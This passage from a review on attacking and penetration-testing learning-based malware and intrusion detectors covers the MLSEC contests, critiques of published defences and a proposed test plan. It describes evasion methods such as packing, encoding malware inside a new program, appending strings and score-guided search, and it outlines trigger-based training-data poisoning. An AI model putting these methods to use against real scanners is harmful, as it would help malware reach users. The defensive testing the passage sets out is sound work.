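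| Alatawi | FGSM, PGD, JSMA, DeepFool, two forms of C&W, ZOO and HopSkipJump, all built on an undefended neural network | No |
| Ennaji and colleagues | Silent probing, a transfer attack and a search along the decision boundary | No |

Chaudhary and Doppalpudi chose suitable tools for their adaptive attack, but it succeeded on only 31.5% of files, compared with 35.2% for plain PGD and 37.2% for C&W. An attacker who knows more should not do worse, since they can always use the plain attack instead. The adaptive attack also stopped after at most 50 queries per file. Athalye and colleagues ran theirs for 100 to 10,000 steps, and they consider it meaningless to limit an attacker's computing power artificially.

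Some of the warning signs are absent. The black-box attacks did worse than the white-box ones, and PGD beat the one-step FGSM even with a third of FGSM's budget. Other signs can't be checked, because the paper gives no results for unlimited changes and reports FGSM at only one of the three budgets it lists. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi also suggest that their defence does well against C&W because the rounding disrupts the gradient, the same effect that misled the designers of image defences. Athalye and colleagues had already bypassed similar rounding in image defences.

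The headline average success rate of 34.4% also understates the risk, because an attacker can try every method on a file and use whichever works. Athalye and colleagues therefore recommend counting the defence as having failed on an input if *any* attack succeeds on it. By that count, at least 37.2% of the files would get through, and perhaps many more if the attacks succeeded on different files.

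The warning signs can't be used to assess Alatawi's results, because they depend on comparing attacks on the defended model and the paper includes none. All eight attacks targeted a separate neural network. The defended models were then trained on altered traffic from those attacks and tested on more traffic from the same attacks. The average attack success rate fell to 3%, from a starting rate that the paper reports as both 41% and 56%.

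Alatawi also trained a classifier that correctly identified which attack had produced an altered record 97% of the time, so the attack programs evidently leave recognisable traces. The defence may have learned those traces, much as the noise-based image detector relied on patterns typical of standard attacks. An adaptive attacker would try to avoid leaving such traces. A fairer transfer test would build the attacks on substitute models with the same defence, as Nasr and colleagues did for Magika. Alatawi limits the claim to the attacks and setting in the paper.

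Ennaji and colleagues report that their defence restored much of the accuracy lost to attacks. Their tables also show how many attacks the detector caught.

| Attack | Accuracy without the defence | Accuracy with it | Attacks caught without it | Attacks caught with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent probing | 85.2% | 89.1% | 18% | 3% |
| Transfer | 25.5% | 61.5% | 95% | 42% |
| Decision boundary | 17.0% | 90.0% | 10% | 1% |

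With the defence, the detector caught fewer attacks in all three tests, but its accuracy rose because most of the traffic was harmless and it raised fewer false alarms. In the main test set, 143,849 of 1,314,720 traffic records were attacks, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have been right 89.1% of the time, the same accuracy as the detector with the defence under silent probing. Ennaji and colleagues argue that confused attackers will take bigger risks and expose themselves, but they didn't test how attackers would respond.

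None of this proves that an adaptive attack would defeat these three defences. Athalye and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none does. Nobody has yet reported trying an adaptive attack on the two intrusion-detection defences.

### How much should the attacker know?

Ennaji and colleagues consider white-box attacks unrealistic because outsiders can't normally see the parameters of an intrusion detector in use. They also cite interviews in which Microsoft researchers found 28 organisations concerned about the relevance of academic research on these attacks. If most attackers know little, a defence that stops only those attackers is still useful, as Apruzzese and colleagues have argued.

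The usual reply is Auguste Kerckhoffs's 1883 principle that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns its design. Only the key needs to stay secret, and changing a key after a leak is much faster than replacing a design. The same reasoning applies to malware scanners, since customers' computers often hold a copy that attackers can take apart, as researchers did with Cylance's.

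This principle allows designers to keep some things secret. Athalye and colleagues accept that a defender may hide the model's weights or its random choices, but they ask designers to assume at least that the attacker knows the architecture and the training method and can send queries. Gmail's keyed preprocessing, whose method is public, fits this rule.

The objection is also to white-box access, which an adaptive attack doesn't always need. An attacker who had read about Ennaji and colleagues' defence could send the same traffic many times and count how often the detector blocked it. The random changes would tend to average out, so the attacker could use the count to estimate roughly how close the traffic was to the threshold. The attacker could also probe slowly enough to avoid triggering the defence. Both methods stay within the black-box limits that Ennaji and colleagues set, and either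 would have tested the defence harder than the three attacks they ran.

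## Penetration tests of learning-based detectors

Ennaji and colleagues could have learned more about their defence by inviting someone to try to break it. Companies often do this with their networks through a *penetration test*, in which a system's owner authorises specialists to attack it as an intruder would and report how far they get.

### How a penetration test differs from an accuracy test

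Designers usually measure a detector's accuracy on held-out data, which are labelled files kept out of training. These files stay the same whatever the detector does. A penetration tester whose file gets blocked changes it and tries again, so the result also depends on the tester's skill and time.

NIST's guide to security testing (Souppaya and Scarfone, 2008) covers tests that look for vulnerabilities and tests that check compliance with a policy. Before either kind, the owner and the testers agree on a scope, which is what will be tested (Penetration Testing Execution Standard, *Pre-engagement Interactions*), and on rules of engagement, which are detailed guidelines and constraints for carrying out the test (NIST, 2008). For a malware scanner, the scope might include the copy on employees' computers but not the vendor's cloud service, and the rules might require testers to keep live malware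 off the office network. The owner must also authorise the test in writing, according to Rolling Thunder Security's summary of the guide, *NIST SP 800-115*.

Unlike an accuracy test, which ends with the detector's verdict, a penetration test follows the attack through to its effect. Suppose testers alter 100 malicious files. The scanner passes 60 of them, 30 of those still run, and a program that monitors behaviour misses 6 of the 30. The scanner's miss rate is 60%, but only 6 attacks succeed. The owner also learns how much the company depends on the monitor, which stopped 24 attacks that would otherwise have succeeded.

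After the owner repairs a weakness, the testers come back. They repeat the original attack and then look for ways around the repair.

### The Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition

An annual contest from 2019 to 2022 let outsiders attack detectors under similar rules. It began when Hyrum Anderson of the security company Endgame suggested the idea to a tester at MRG Effitas, which evaluates antivirus products.

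In the malware track, contestants received 50 malicious Windows programs and altered them to get past several models. They scored one point for each model that an altered program evaded, provided the program still worked. To check this, the organisers ran the program in a sandbox and compared its traces, such as the files it created, with those of the original.

| Year | Models to evade | Attackers' access | People registered | Best malware score |
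|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Three from the organisers | Code and parameters | About 70 | 150 out of 150 |
| 2020 | One from the organisers, two from contestants | Outputs; also the organisers' model itself | About 60 | 150 out of 150 |
| 2021 | Six from contestants | Verdicts | More than 120 | 196 out of 300 |

The 2019 models were MalConv, a version of MalConv with non-negative weights, and a LightGBM model trained on EMBER features. None was fit for use as a product. According to Elastic's *Machine Learning Static Evasion Competition*, the organisers adjusted the thresholds so that every model detected all 50 original files. As a result, the two MalConv models also flagged more than half of harmless files, while LightGBM flagged fewer than 0.5%.

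Even with such aggressive thresholds, the models missed every file in the winning entry. The winner, William Fleshman, had co-written the 2018 paper that proposed non-negative weights for MalConv. According to MRG Effitas' *Machine learning evasion contest*, another contestant matched his score within hours, and 11 people evaded at least one model. Most contestants appended data, added sections from harmless programs or used packers. ESET's *Evading machine learning detection in a cyber-secure world* describes how a contestant named Debski combined a modified packer against LightGBM with appended strings against the MalConv models.

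In 2020, contestants could also enter detectors. Each had to block less than 1% of harmless files, miss less than 10% of malware and return a result within five seconds. Only two entries qualified. In *No Need to Teach New Tricks to Old Malware*, Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2020) describe building one of them and then winning the attack track.

They started by appending harmless strings and random bytes, which got 36 of the 50 files past the organisers' model, 8 past their own and none past the third. They then put each malicious program inside a new program, encoded it to disguise its contents and added function imports that the new program never used. This got all 50 files past all three models, though it probably helped that they knew how one of the models worked because it was their own.

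The third model, PEberus, won the defence track despite that defeat. *Against All Odds* (Quiring, Pirch and colleagues, 2020) describes it as combining several classifiers with a stateful defence, which takes earlier submissions into account. PEberus also addressed the gap between what a detector reads in a file and what the program does.

No contestant achieved a perfect malware score in the 2021 MLSEC competition. CUJO AI's *Announcing the Winners of the 2021 MLSEC* reports that the top contestants got between 25 and 32 files past all six models, and that the best models missed fewer than 0.2% of almost 90,000 files that contestants had altered to evade them. That is fewer than 180 files, and a few skilled contestants could account for most of them. A low miss rate over all attempts therefore gives little idea of what the best attacker can do.

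The 2022 edition replaced the malware track with face recognition and kept a phishing track. Adversa AI's *MLSec 2022* explains that contestants in 2021 had fooled the phishing detectors by encoding a page so that it decoded itself in the browser. The organisers trained some of the new models on the decoded page. This stopped the old attacks, but contestants found others.

### What defenders learned

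Testing a detector on old attacks was a poor substitute for testing it against an active attacker. Before the 2020 contest, Ceschin and colleagues tested their detector on 594 altered files from 2019, and it caught 88.9% of them. Within months, the same researchers had got every file in the new contest past it.

The detector's training data mattered too. An earlier version trained on Brazilian malware did badly on the contest's files from 2019, and a version trained on the EMBER dataset did badly on Brazilian malware. Companies should therefore test a detector on the kind of malware they receive.

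Checking that altered malware still worked was harder than the organisers expected. In 2019, their system rejected some valid files and accepted some broken ones. CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* describes a different bug that, in the last five days of the 2020 contest, made the system accept files that crashed. The organisers noticed it after they had chosen Ryan Reeves as the winner, and he lost first place. In 2021, a team from Kaspersky had about 180 points before the sandbox check, enough for second place, but finished sixth because its test system differed from the contest's and some of its files no longer behaved correctly.

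Kaspersky's team also found that several models flagged ordinary programs such as Notepad and Paint, and that the model that won the defence track flagged most of the clean files the team tried. All six models had met the 1% limit on false positives on the organisers' hidden test set. The team suspected that contestants and organisers had both used EMBER. If so, the limit measured false positives on familiar data, and some of the resistance to evasion in 2021 may have come from models that flagged unfamiliar files too often.

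MRG Effitas found that signature scanners still caught most files with appended data, which supports combining signatures with learned models. But it expected the combination to produce more false positives. As an example, it packed the Windows calculator with three commercial or free packers, and learned detectors flagged the packed files even though they were harmless.

### A successor for Android

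The competition appears to have ended with the 2022 edition. Its closest successor is the *Robust Android Malware Detection Competition* by Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues, held at a machine learning security conference in April 2025. Contestants submitted only detectors and the organisers supplied the attacks as software, so the newer competition was closer to a standard benchmark than to a penetration test.

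One track tested detectors on altered feature lists, another tested them on altered real apps, and a third measured how their performance changed as apps changed over time. In *DeepTrust*, Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà (2025) describe their detector, which won the feature-list track. It uses two neural networks with different adversarial training. If the first network isn't confident that an app is malicious, the second examines it, and the system may then return to the first network's answer. The table shows the share of malware that each of three detectors caught.

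| Detector | No changes | Up to 25 features changed | Up to 100 features changed | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 78.3% | 43.3% | 19.9% | 0.98% |
| Sec-SVM | 75.4% | 15.0% | 5.4% | 0.44% |
| DREBIN | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0% | 0.36% |

DeepTrust and DREBIN caught almost the same share of unaltered malware, so an accuracy test would not have revealed the difference in robustness. But DeepTrust blocked nearly three times as many harmless apps, and it still missed four out of five malicious apps with 100 changes.

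Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues argue that attackers struggle because they can't tell which network produced an answer. The competition's attack could query the detector without limit but didn't know how the networks were arranged. An adaptive attack could lower both networks' scores at once and might do better.

When an attacker who knew neither the model nor its features altered real apps, DeepTrust caught 77.7% of them, while DREBIN caught 3.8%. DeepTrust was not an official entry in the track that used this attack.

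### What a test without evasions can prove

Suppose a tester picks 50 malicious files at random, alters each in the same way, and the scanner blocks them all. The true evasion rate for this alteration could still be above zero. If it is p, and the files are independent, the chance of seeing no evasions is (1 − p)⁵⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{n}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

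For n = 50 this gives 5.8%. Dividing 3 by the number of files gives nearly the same answer. To lower the limit to 1%, the tester needs 299 files without an evasion, and to lower it to 0.1%, about 3,000.

Malware files are often related, which weakens the result. Ceschin and colleagues found that the 50 files in the 2020 contest belonged to 30 families. If files from the same family always gave the same outcome, the contest would provide only 30 independent trials, and the upper limit would rise to 9.5%.

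The calculation also applies only to files altered in the way the tester chose. For example, a file might have ten settings that an attacker can switch on or off, and a scanner might miss it in only one of the 1,024 combinations. Fifty random combinations would include that one about 5% of the time. But if the scanner reveals a score, and each correct setting lowers it a little, an attacker can change one setting at a time, keep the changes that lower the score, and find the missed combination in at most 11 queries. The 5.8% limit from the random test does not apply to this search, even though the scanner is the same.

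*Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge* (2018) tested small changes to malware, which caused four antivirus products to miss between 13% and 78% of the altered files. The changes hardly affected two learned models, which the paper called immune to the technique. In a 2019 contest, people who could study three learned models and search for weaknesses got every file past them. The contest used different models, but the 2018 result could not have ruled out a successful search against the two it covered.

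### Tools for testing

Several tools can carry out parts of a test. Demetrio and Biggio (2021) present *secml-malware*, a Python library for attacking Windows malware detectors, with or without knowledge of their parameters. It changes programs in ways meant to preserve what they do. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022) describes a companion tool, ToucanStrike, that lets testers run these attacks by typing commands instead of writing code. The paper also lists which attacks need a sandbox check afterwards.

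The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which CERT recommended after the Cylance case, covers many kinds of model and includes evasion, poisoning and extraction attacks. Because it is general, testers have to add the rules that keep a modified program working. Microsoft built Counterfit to assess its own AI systems, then released it so that security teams could run such attacks. Microsoft's *Attack AI systems in Machine Learning Evasion Competition* (2021) offered a bonus prize for the best entry that used and extended Counterfit.

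Testers can use MITRE's ATLAS to plan a test and to describe their methods in terms that other teams recognise, but it does not automate any of the work. Its case studies vary in quality, as the entry on the VirusTotal samples showed.

All four resources existed by 2021, so before relying on one, testers should check when it was last updated and whether it includes more recent attacks. They should also use more than one. *MAB-Malware* (2020) compared its own attack program with two others on 5,000 malicious files, using the MalConv and LightGBM models from the 2019 contest. An attack from secml-malware succeeded on 63.6% of files against one model and 50.0% against the other, and Gym-Malware did worse. A team that ran either of these alone would have concluded that the models stopped many attacks, although contestants had got all 50 of their files past both models.

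### A test plan for one malware scanner

The following plan is for a company that uses a learning-based scanner on its employees' computers. The vendor retrains the scanner regularly, partly on suspicious files that customers submit.

The scope of a penetration test should specify the detector's exact version, its threshold and whether it can contact the vendor's cloud. Testers work on isolated computers and don't upload altered files to VirusTotal, because other vendors could obtain them. An attack succeeds if the file passes the detector at its normal settings, runs, and contacts a server that the testers control.

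The testers then work through three *access levels*. They start with the least access, so that inside knowledge can't influence the outsider's round.

| Round | What the testers receive | What the result tells the company |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | An ordinary customer's copy, with verdicts only | What a criminal who buys the product could do |
| Informed outsider | The features and the training method as well | What could happen after someone reverse-engineers it |
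| Insider | Parameters and scores as well | How weak the detector is in the worst case |

Testing the *training-data route* requires the vendor's help, because nobody should poison a live product. Testers submit harmless files containing a trigger to a separate copy of the vendor's system, through the normal customer channel. They count how many of these files reach the training set, which the published backdoor studies did not measure. The vendor then trains a test model on that set, and the testers check whether the model misses malware containing the trigger.

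For *probing*, testers build a copy of the scanner from a fixed number of verdicts, perhaps 4,000. They should measure how often the copy agrees with the scanner on files the scanner gets wrong. They also record whether anyone at the vendor noticed the queries.

The evasion test uses recent malware from many families. Testers first run every original file in the sandbox, because some samples no longer work. They try simple methods, such as packing and adding harmless content, before gradient-based attacks. An altered file counts only if it shows the same malicious behaviour as the original. The test should limit hours or queries, not the number of changed bytes.

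*Cost per success* depends heavily on how many files the attacker needs. If building an attack takes 80 hours at $100 an hour, and each working file then costs $5, a single success costs $8,005. A thousand successes cost $13,000, or $13 each. The $8,005 figure matters to a company worried about a targeted break-in, and the $13 figure to one worried about mass email. Testers should report setup costs separately so that readers can work out both.

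After the vendor repairs the detector, the old and new versions scan the same harmless files, including the company's own software and the installers its employees use. If the new version blocks none of 3,000 randomly chosen files that the old one allowed, the 95% upper limit on the rate of new false positives is about 0.1%, which could still mean 100 new false alarms per 100,000 harmless files. The contest's experience suggests drawing these files from a source the vendor did not use for training.

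In the *retest*, the testers repeat the successful attacks, then attack the repair itself for an agreed number of hours. They should test every edition the company uses, because a repair may not reach all of them. Cylance's repair, for example, did not reach its home edition.

### What laws and standards ask for

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be suitably accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The article doesn't prescribe penetration tests, but without something similar, a provider would find it hard to show that its measures work.

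Most of these duties were to apply from August 2026. An amending law delayed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026).

Ordinary malware scanners and spam filters probably fall outside Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which applies only to high-risk systems. The list of high-risk uses includes safety components of critical infrastructure, but under recital 55, components used solely for cybersecurity should not count. A security tool that also evaluates employees' behaviour might be covered, because the list includes systems for monitoring workers. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is more relevant to scanners. It lists software that searches for malware as an important product category and requires manufacturers to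 test the security of their products regularly, but it has no separate test for evasion of a learned model.

Standards bodies offer more specific but voluntary guidance. The 2025 NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues helps testers choose attacks but does not set a pass mark. The European standards body ETSI's specification TS 104 223 (2025) sets baseline security requirements for AI, and later became the European standard EN 304 223. It requires developers to test the security of systems before release and recommends independent testers with relevant skills. A vendor could follow either document and still run a weak test, because neither specifies how long or how hard testers should try.

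### Objections to testing

Penetration tests are expensive, and few organisations are equipped for them. Microsoft reported in 2021 that 25 of 28 organisations it surveyed lacked the right tools to secure their AI systems. A small company that buys a scanner can hardly pay for months of specialist work. The vendor is better able to pay for a test, since one test can benefit all its customers, and buyers can ask for the results.

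Some useful tests take little effort. CUJO AI uploaded ten of the 2020 contest's original files to VirusTotal, where an average of 79% of antivirus engines detected them. The winners' altered versions lowered this to 62%. Putting the originals into self-extracting archives, which requires no knowledge of machine learning, lowered it to 53%. Ten files are a small sample, and engines on VirusTotal may lack protections that the full products have, but a company could run the same test on its own scanner in an afternoon.

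Publishing the results of a test can help criminals. Ceschin and colleagues released the code they had used to hide malware, along with a website where users could create altered malware and test it against several detectors. Their files also evaded some commercial products that the contest had not targeted. Elastic defends public testing, arguing that secrecy provides no security and that defenders benefit from learning how attackers might evade them.

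That is a good reason to tell defenders about a weakness, but it doesn't require publishing a working tool. Testers can give the vendor everything, wait for the repair, and then publish the method and the numbers, much as Nasr and colleagues did with Gmail. If a vendor never publishes anything, however, customers can't judge whether the test was any good.

Customers may also become too confident in a detector that passes a test. The testers may have been unskilled or short of time, or the scope may have excluded the easiest attack. The competition, for instance, gave contestants finished programs to alter, whereas Elastic notes that real attackers more often change the source code or the way they compile it. A report can reduce this risk by stating the testers' access, hours and queries, the attacks they tried and the attacks they left out. A buyer can assess a claim such as "Two testers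 found no working evasion in 80 hours, using verdicts only", though the result applies only until the vendor next retrains the model.
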